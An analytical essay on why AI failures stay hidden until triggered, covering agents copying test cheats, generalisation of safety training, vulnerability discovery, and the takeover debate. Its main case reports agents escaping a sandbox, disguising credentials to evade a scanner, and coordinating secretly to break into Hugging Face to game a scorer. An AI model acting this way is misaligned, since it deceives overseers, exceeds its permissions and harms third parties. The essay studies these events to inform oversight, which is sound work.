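A teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass the test, and the "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted, but many copied it even when it wasn't. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Permission also mattered without an example to copy. Of 68 lone agents told only that code passing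 the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated.

Honest agents could help if they spoke up early. In one comparison, after an honest agent warned the team that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

The effect varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which models copy more may depend on the setting. Most of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

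The cheating also did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbours on the first problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

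A developer who tested this model on its own would have correctly reported a 7% failure rate, but that figure would have been little use for predicting what teams of agents would do. Deployment could reveal the difference fairly quickly if developers checked the agents' code, but if they relied on the faulty tests, they would see more and more tasks apparently completed.

### How far a correction carries over

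Developers can't retrain a model on every situation it will meet, so they need corrections that work beyond the examples. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a mathematical reason why safe behaviour may carry over less well than the ability to do a task. They use the Lipschitz constant, a measure of how sharply the right response can change when the task changes slightly. If *K*(*Q*) is the right way to control a system for task *Q*, the constant is the smallest number *L* for which

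‖*K*(*Q*₁) − *K*(*Q*₂)‖ ≤ *L*‖*Q*₁ − *Q*₂‖

for every pair of tasks. When *L* is small, a model that has learned the right response to one task already has nearly the right response to similar ones. When it is large, two similar tasks may need very different responses. A drone flying over open ground, for example, needs only a slightly different route if its destination moves by a metre. If it also has to avoid a danger zone, the same small move might mean going round the other side.

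Slutzky's team proved that, for a standard type of control problem and under certain conditions, the constant can be arbitrarily larger when the controller must also withstand disturbances. They then trained a simulated drone and a language-model agent for customer records to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on tasks seen in training, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The theorem covers a much simpler system than a language model, but the experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to such simple systems.

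Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how much the choice of training examples matters. Kutasov and colleagues began with the obvious correction, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

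They then trained a model on conversations less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI in these examples had no tools and no dilemma of its own. This worked as well as the best training on test-like situations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training directly on the observed failure had nearly eliminated it, which also removed some of the evidence that anything was wrong.

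OpenAI has found that a small amount of training on good behaviour can improve a model's behaviour more widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without these conversations, and its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

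In another version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. The beneficial training also made models more resistant to harmful instructions and to later training on bad medical answers, though Jagadeesh and colleagues said they needed more work to find out why.

Other researchers have taught models the principles behind the desired behaviour before or during safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of how they should behave. They found that this changed what the models learned from the same safety training afterwards and substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model starts from a written specification and a list of domains, produces its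 own training tasks and grades the results. The paper reports broad improvements outside the training data.

These results are strong evidence that retraining can fix cases beyond those developers show the model. They also suggest that learning from deployment works better when developers treat a failure as a sign of a wider problem, as people with the security mindset recommend, than when they train on close copies of the failure.

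But a model could improve on all 53 evaluations and still respond badly to a cue that none of them contained, much as the models trained on a little insecure code passed the ordinary tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. They keep some evaluations very different from the training data, so that an improvement there is evidence that the correction has spread beyond that data. But to find a cue that nobody has thought of, developers have to audit the model for hidden behaviour instead of waiting for users to come across it.

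## Failures that attackers search for

Some triggers never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker can create them on purpose. FFmpeg, a program that most large video services rely on, had a fault that appeared only if a single frame of video contained 65,536 separately coded slices. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mark places that belonged to no slice, so it mistook the last slice, which was also numbered 65,535, for empty space and crashed. Ordinary viewing might never have exposed the fault, but someone who had read the code could have built such a frame deliberately.

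If FFmpeg had decoded a billion ordinary videos without this failure, the rule of three would show that the failure affects fewer than about three ordinary videos in a billion. That limit is useful for people who watch films, but it doesn't apply to an attacker's videos, because every one of them could cause the failure. The risk from attackers depends on how many such faults exist and how hard they are to find. Security researchers usually call a fault a bug, or a vulnerability if an attacker can use it.

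### Anderson's calculation

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer for the Irish Republican Army, and can test the program for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to stop him. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. After one year:

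bugs Paddy expects to find: 1,000,000 × 1,000/10⁹ = 1

bugs Brian expects to find: 1,000,000 × 10,000,000/10⁹ ≈ 10,000

chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug: 10,000,000/10⁹ ≈ 1%

In Anderson's paper, Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding the one that Paddy finds, but Anderson's assumptions imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The smaller figures strengthen his argument, because Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and is still very likely to miss Paddy's bug. To have a 95% chance of finding it, he would need about 3 billion hours, or 300 years at the same pace.

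The model of reliability growth gives a more general version. Suppose a program has *N* bugs, each with a chance *r* of turning up in an hour of testing. A defender tests for *D* hours and repairs everything he finds, and then an attacker tests for *a* hours. If *ra* is small,

bugs the attacker expects to find ≈ *aNr* exp(−*rD*)

With Anderson's numbers, *rD* is only 0.01, so Brian's repairs lower Paddy's expected finds from 1 to 0.99. The result is very different for a program with fewer bugs that are easier to find.

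| | A million bugs, a billion hours each | A thousand bugs, a million hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's expected finds in 1,000 hours, before repairs | 1 | 1 |
| Share of bugs the defender finds in 10 million hours | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| Attacker's expected finds in 1,000 hours, after repairs | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

So whether repair protects a program depends largely on whether the defender can search long enough to find most of its bugs.

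Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 helpers or has to trade information with other attackers, but Brian still has only a 1% chance of having found the bug they use. Fixing many bugs at once helps more. If half of the serious bugs are of one type, for example, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) might remove them all. Developers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, though Anderson thought commercial pressures made this unlikely.

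The calculation also assumes that both sides search at random and equally well, that all bugs are equally hard to find, and that one bug is enough for a break-in. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real software.

### How long vulnerabilities survive

If software were like Anderson's example, people would keep finding vulnerabilities at about the same rate no matter how many they fixed. Rescorla reported in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that the available data could not rule this out.

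*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. The study tracked vulnerabilities that were already in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the next seven and a half years and 28 in the second half. Removing 58 vulnerabilities from a million equally obscure ones would have made no measurable difference, so the decline suggests that there were far fewer to find. But the study could not measure how hard people were looking, so the decline could also reflect a loss of interest. Progress was also slow. Half of the reported vulnerabilities lasted more than 2.6 years, and a statistical model suggested that a third of the original ones were still there at the end.

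In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both, although newly written code was not reliably safer. A tenth of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years. The latest releases may look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their vulnerabilities.

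In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) found that vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects lasted about four years on average, from about two in the Chromium browser to seven in the encryption software OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if every vulnerability in a project had the same chance of discovery each day, however old it was. The researchers concluded that people seem to discover vulnerabilities in random order, which supports one of Anderson's assumptions.

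Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect of fuzzing, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Modern fuzzing tools became common in open-source projects around 2016, but the average lifetime of vulnerabilities in Linux did not visibly fall. Newer tools kept finding old bugs in parts of Linux that people had already fuzzed extensively. Fuzzing still found thousands of Linux bugs, many of which never entered the public lists of vulnerabilities.

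All of these studies could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found.

### Old bugs that AI found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was the FFmpeg fault, which began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. People had fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of random videos and missed it.

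Another was in OpenBSD, in code added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. The code tracked which parts of a transmission had arrived. It checked where each range of received data ended, but not where it began. In ordinary traffic the beginning is always close to the expected position. If it was about two billion positions away, a calculation overflowed, the program treated the same number as both below one limit and above another, and the machine crashed. Ordinary traffic would never have revealed the fault, but an attacker could have used it to crash machines repeatedly.

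Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code, an isolated computer to run it on and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

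Some of these bugs were more dangerous than others, and the researchers thought the FFmpeg one would be hard to turn into a working attack. But when professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports, they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

Fixing vulnerabilities was much slower than finding them. When Anthropic published its account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, partly because people were checking reports before sending them. Anderson had imagined a similar problem, in which Brian sends Microsoft so many bug reports that the company starts to ignore him.

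Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of these bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. One of the bugs Mozilla described was 20 years old and another was 15. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

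The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". That is possible, but Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not yet found all the latent bugs, and developers keep adding new code.

Anderson's model suggests what might happen if such AI tools made both sides' searches 1,000 times as efficient. Before any repairs, Paddy would find about 1,000 bugs in his 1,000 hours. If Brian first searched for 10 million hours and repaired everything he found, Paddy would have less than a 5% chance of finding even one. Carlini and colleagues similarly predict a lasting advantage for defenders, after a difficult transition in which attackers might gain. But for the model's result to hold, Brian would have to make nearly a million repairs,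 and the tools would have to find every kind of bug equally well.

Fixing bugs helps more when an attacker needs several of them. Firefox runs web pages inside protective layers, so an attacker who breaks one usually has to break others too. If an attacker needs a bug in each of three independent layers and finds an average of one per layer per year, the chance of finding all three within a year is about 25%. Halving the number of bugs in every layer cuts this to about 6%. An attack is still possible, as Mythos Preview showed when it combined four vulnerabilities to break out of a browser's protections.

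Mozilla also benefited from an earlier general repair. Researchers had reported several ways to escape one of Firefox's layers by tampering with certain shared objects. Developers changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects by default, instead of fixing each escape separately. The AI models later tried this route many times and failed. For language models, repairing known attacks has generally helped against those attacks and close variants, but people have kept finding new attacks that work.

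### When both sides find the same bugs

Brian's repairs would protect the army much better if he and Paddy tended to find the same bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, used a private collection of vulnerabilities to estimate how often different people find the same one. Each vulnerability had only a 5.7% chance of being discovered by someone else within a year, and the vulnerabilities stayed usable for 6.9 years on average. If that rate held steady, other people would know about roughly a third of them after seven years.

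These figures are uncertain. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that 40% of its vulnerabilities became public over the whole period. A vulnerability seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* said the typical life was closer to one year.

AI tools seem to have made shared discoveries much more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle Linux security reports, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Tarreau said that most were now correct and that, every day, different people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. The Linux kernel's security documentation now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same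 day. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

If defenders have already fixed 90% of the bugs an attacker would find, the attacker has to work about ten times as long to find a usable one. But this also makes delay more dangerous. Maintainers have traditionally kept a vulnerability secret until a fix was ready. Coopersmith's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) continues a discussion in which another maintainer was tempted to give up secrecy for bugs found with language models. Coopersmith thought others facing similar floods of reports agreed.

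Overlap between teams' findings can also help defenders estimate how many bugs there are. If two teams each find 100 bugs and 50 are the same, each has found half of the other's bugs. This suggests that each has found about half of all the bugs, for a total of about 200. The estimate is too low when some bugs are easier to find than others. Two teams using the same AI model might find almost the same bugs and conclude that few remain, when the model has missed others that an attacker with a different method could still find.

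### Why successful attacks go unreported

Researchers report duplicates because they want credit or a fix, but successful attackers usually keep quiet so they can use the bug again. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) searched antivirus records for malicious files that had used vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them. It identified 18 such vulnerabilities, including 11 that nobody had known were attacked before disclosure. A typical attack lasted 312 days. The search could only find attacks on vulnerabilities that eventually became public, so it would have missed any that attackers kept secret.

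Some people who are supposed to protect the public also have reasons to keep the flaws they find secret. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff discover a bug that lets them break into Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency head would get credit for successful spying, while superiors would probably never learn of foreign attacks that used the same bug.

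A company that hosts a language model can search its records for past attacks once it knows what to look for, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of what attackers try on downloaded copies.

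## Failures that appear only when models gain new abilities or permissions

Some failures can't happen, even when an attacker tries to cause them, until a model gains a new ability or permission. For example, an assistant can't make a wrong payment until someone connects it to a bank.

Suppose an AI assistant would send one payment in 100 to the wrong account if it were connected to a bank. Ten million conversations from before the connection would look the same whether or not it had this flaw, so they provide no evidence about it. Once the assistant can make payments, there is a 95% chance of at least one error in about 300 payments. Whether this is an acceptable way to discover the flaw depends on whether the bank can reverse the payment.

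New abilities can have the same effect, even if they improve gradually. Suppose a harmful act takes ten steps, and a model succeeds at each one half the time. It will complete all ten in about one attempt in 1,000. If its successor succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete all ten in about 35% of attempts.

Greater persistence can also expose a latent fault. If each try has a 1% chance of getting round a restriction, a model that gives up after two tries succeeds about 2% of the time, and one that tries 300 times succeeds about 95% of the time. In both examples, the later model may be no more inclined to misbehave than the earlier one. The earlier model had the same fault but could not carry the behaviour through, so the fault stayed latent.

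### A model that did not give up

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had this kind of persistence. It had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. One internal test gave it the task from a public contest, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

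The model followed the contest's instructions. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block outside access, and spent an hour finding a weakness that let it post to GitHub. OpenAI reported that earlier models had found no weakness and had given up on that part of the task. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The submission leaked only a useful training technique, but OpenAI couldn't undo the leak.

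In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential and wrote openly that it did this to keep the scanner from recognising it. Many of OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable on its own, so the company built a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause the session. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to retain them better.

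When OpenAI replayed a small set of these situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access.

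This is good evidence for giving a more capable model to a few closely monitored users first, because experience with the earlier models could not have shown what this one would do after an hour of trying. But the replays tested the repair on situations that had already gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence about what a model with further abilities would do.

### From a missing file to a break-in

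OpenAI published its account of that model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package service that many agents shared. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and cooperation and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

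OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence of events.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, one left a note asking others for a missing file; others found such notes and began replying | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
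| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | A security alert led responders to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Opened a security incident, removed a shared credential, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
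| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert on the 19th, linked its agents to the break-in on the 20th and announced this on the 21st |

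The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied some private data and code. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The repair in early July dealt well with the visible failure. Staff found out how the agents had gained control of the package service, blocked that route and told the service's maker about the weakness. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders handling the outage did not understand the board's significance, although other staff had already seen signs of it. About a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were using other features of the same service to communicate and reach the internet.

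Rebuilding the service could not change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for getting round restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. This sort of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI believes the communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

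The package service and the model therefore both had faults, and the July repair addressed only the service. Repairing the model would have meant making it stop when it could not complete a task by permitted means, regardless of what other routes were open.

The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events from the attack on Hugging Face. The company might have learned of its role in the attack without that alert, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

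### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

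The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the automated scorer so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

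Impossible tasks seem to have been an important trigger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these probably had no solution. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to find and use the board.

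Together the agents could do things that probably none of them could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, for instance by trying to crash the program they were supposed to exploit. A few acted as coordinators and handed out work. Wijk and colleagues thought that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the results. If so, OpenAI would not have seen those results by testing agents individually, however long the tests ran.

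The board also changed what agents were willing to do. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused, and one of them wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

The investigators had considerable access, but their study had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so numerous and long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine the earlier training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent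 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents involved in the attack, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it had prohibited what they did.

### Fewer safeguards before release than after it

Releasing a model in stages makes sense if the early stages are the safest ones. In this incident, a highly capable model ran for longer than any public product allowed, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI gives its customers' models. OpenAI left out safeguards that block hacking because they would have prevented it from measuring how well the models could hack, so the evaluation depended on the sandbox to contain the models.

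ChatGPT's record in public use could not have revealed the problem. ChatGPT could have handled billions of conversations safely with a weaker model that had less time to work, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and filters for dangerous requests. None of those conversations would have tested a stronger model with more time and without those instructions and filters.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce this more than 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction in the 700 attackers would have left seven. The number might well have been lower, since most agents joined an attack that others had started. But even a few could matter, because a single agent made the original break-in possible by finding usable credentials and sharing them.

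OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But after studying the incident, OpenAI had made the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the estimate partly reflects hindsight.

The company has since made changes well beyond the package service. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its stronger models with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to report broken tasks and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. These changes could prevent failures quite unlike this one. Defenders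 of learning from experience would hope for such a response, but the company made these changes only after a break-in at another company.

### Does a critical attempt come without a rehearsal?

In Yudkowsky's view, incidents like this leave the main problem unsolved. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try".

1. Above some level of ability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
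2. Developers must therefore do their trial and error on systems too weak to do that.
3. A more powerful system will have options that the weaker ones lacked. Some problems may appear only then, and others may return after an early patch seemed to remove them.
4. So whatever made the weaker systems safe has to keep working in conditions where nobody could safely test it.

Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and that they could deliberately try to produce later problems early. But he thought this would be hard, because they would have to foresee all the problems that matter, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work later. He gave the example of an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, around half of the problems would first appear after it, when developers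 could no longer assume that good behaviour was sincere.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that people would have to get the critical attempt right. He disagreed that they could learn little beforehand about how to do so, and said the two claims were easy to confuse. He argued that researchers could reproduce alignment failures in weaker models and study them with ordinary experiments. He worried more about institutions, because nothing would force a company to solve the problem before building a more powerful system.

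Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree largely about how much of what people learn from earlier AI systems will carry over to dangerously capable ones. A pilot's first solo flight has to succeed, but the pilot has already flown with an instructor in the same aircraft and under much the same conditions. Yudkowsky expects a dangerously capable AI to differ from its predecessors in ways that matter, while Christiano expects it to be similar enough for practice with them to be useful.

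The 2026 incident gives each of them some support. The agents' unauthorised communication returned soon after a patch, as Yudkowsky said problems might, though by a different route and not because of a large jump in intelligence. But the behaviour first appeared in a mild form two months before the attack, when an agent asked for a missing file. Researchers could have studied it then at little risk.

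Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, put more weight on those early signs. They believe AI's dangers will develop continuously enough for people to notice and respond. They think the summer's incidents support this, because the behaviour became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and were bad at covering their tracks. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so companies should invest in controlling agents and not rely on alignment alone. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with ability if companies and governments invest in it.

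They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first mistake matters for Narayanan's older argument that real-world testing limits how fast AI can advance, because developers have to wait for failures to learn from and people may not want to be test subjects. Cotra described this argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. The need for such testing may slow the spread of a product, but the research model broke into another company without ever having a public user.

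Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion, speaking for herself. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be capable of setting up and maintaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. If later models joined and protected it while the company handed over more of its work, the agents might eventually control the company and its next models. She did not predict a takeover within six months.

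Cotra interprets the agents' poor concealment differently from Kapoor and Narayanan. The agents that altered records were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no reasoning about deceiving human investigators. Cotra therefore thought the agents could have hidden much better if they had been trying to deceive human investigators, and she was not sure people would get another warning this clear. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent disguised at least one action as another, though all the cases they saw were small. OpenAI said the attempts it had observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

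A severe failure can occur without a milder one first, even when a model's abilities improve gradually. In the ten-step example, each step became less than twice as reliable, but the chance of completing all ten rose more than 350-fold. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not have to follow a smaller attack with one plane and 100 deaths. Warnings are more likely when agents repeatedly attempt a harmful act and fail visibly, as some did in May and June.

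The views lead to different predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect more capable agents to cause further incidents that people can detect while the damage is limited, and good controls to prevent many of them. Cotra would expect some of the most important misbehaviour to become harder to see. Christiano's view implies that solutions found in weaker models will often help with stronger ones, while Yudkowsky's implies that some will fail when the model gains dangerous new options.

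A year without visible incidents would not settle the dispute between Cotra on one side and Kapoor and Narayanan on the other, because better control and better concealment would both produce that result. Some incidents have already taken time to come out. In September, after the main reports, details emerged of OpenAI agents using an old wiki to communicate and trying to upload malicious software to a public repository. Letting independent investigators search the complete training and evaluation records, including those from periods without alarms, would be more informative.

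## How an improving record can produce false confidence

A dangerous fault can persist through a year without visible incidents. Developers who know that rare failures would not show up in complaints could see complaints fall and stay as worried as before. The claim that an improving record makes people underestimate the remaining danger is about how people and organisations think, so it needs its own evidence. It also needs a standard for how much confidence is justified, because a good record usually does justify some extra confidence.

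### How far a record should move the odds

Bayes' rule supplies the standard:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the record with the fault ÷ chance of the record without it)

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their model has a particular dangerous fault. People then use the model a million times, and no one reports the failure the fault would cause. If the fault doesn't exist, the developers were certain to get no reports. If it does exist, the chance of getting no reports depends on how often the fault would cause a failure that someone reports.

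| Reports to expect if the fault exists | Chance of no report in a million uses | Chance of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| one in 100,000 uses | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| one in a million uses | 37% | 8.4% |
| one in 100 million uses | 99% | 19.8% |
| one in a billion uses | 99.9% | 19.98% |
| none, because the model lacks the ability to fail this way | 100% | 20% |

If users report only one failure in a thousand, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses leads to just one report per 100 million uses. A record with no reports of that failure therefore barely changes the odds that the system has it.

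Falling complaints about ordinary errors may suggest that a team is careful, which is only indirect evidence about a rare, dangerous fault. Suppose half of all teams are careful and leave the fault in 10% of their models, while the other half leave it in 50%. Careful teams have a 90% chance of halving complaints each year, and careless teams have a 30% chance. The chance that a team's model has the fault starts at 30%, then falls to 20% after one year of halved complaints and to 14% after two. It can never fall below 10%, however long the improvement lasts, because even careful teams leave the fault that often. Developers who treated every good year as equally strong evidence would end up far too confident.

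### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, but NASA had continued to fly the shuttle.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown successfully 24 times before the accident. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure, which made it weak evidence that they were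 right.

Feynman thought the erosion was a warning, because the designers had not meant the O-rings to erode. To see how strong such a warning can be, suppose (with invented numbers) that a sound joint erodes on 1% of flights, a dangerous one erodes on 50%, and erosion in a dangerous joint destroys the shuttle one time in 20. If a flight returns with an eroded seal, the odds that the joint is dangerous rise by a factor of 0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 47.5. Someone who considers only the safe return would instead lower the odds slightly, multiplying them by about 0.98.

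NASA officials were reassured by how little a space shuttle O-ring had eroded. The erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry a certain load without cracking. If that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

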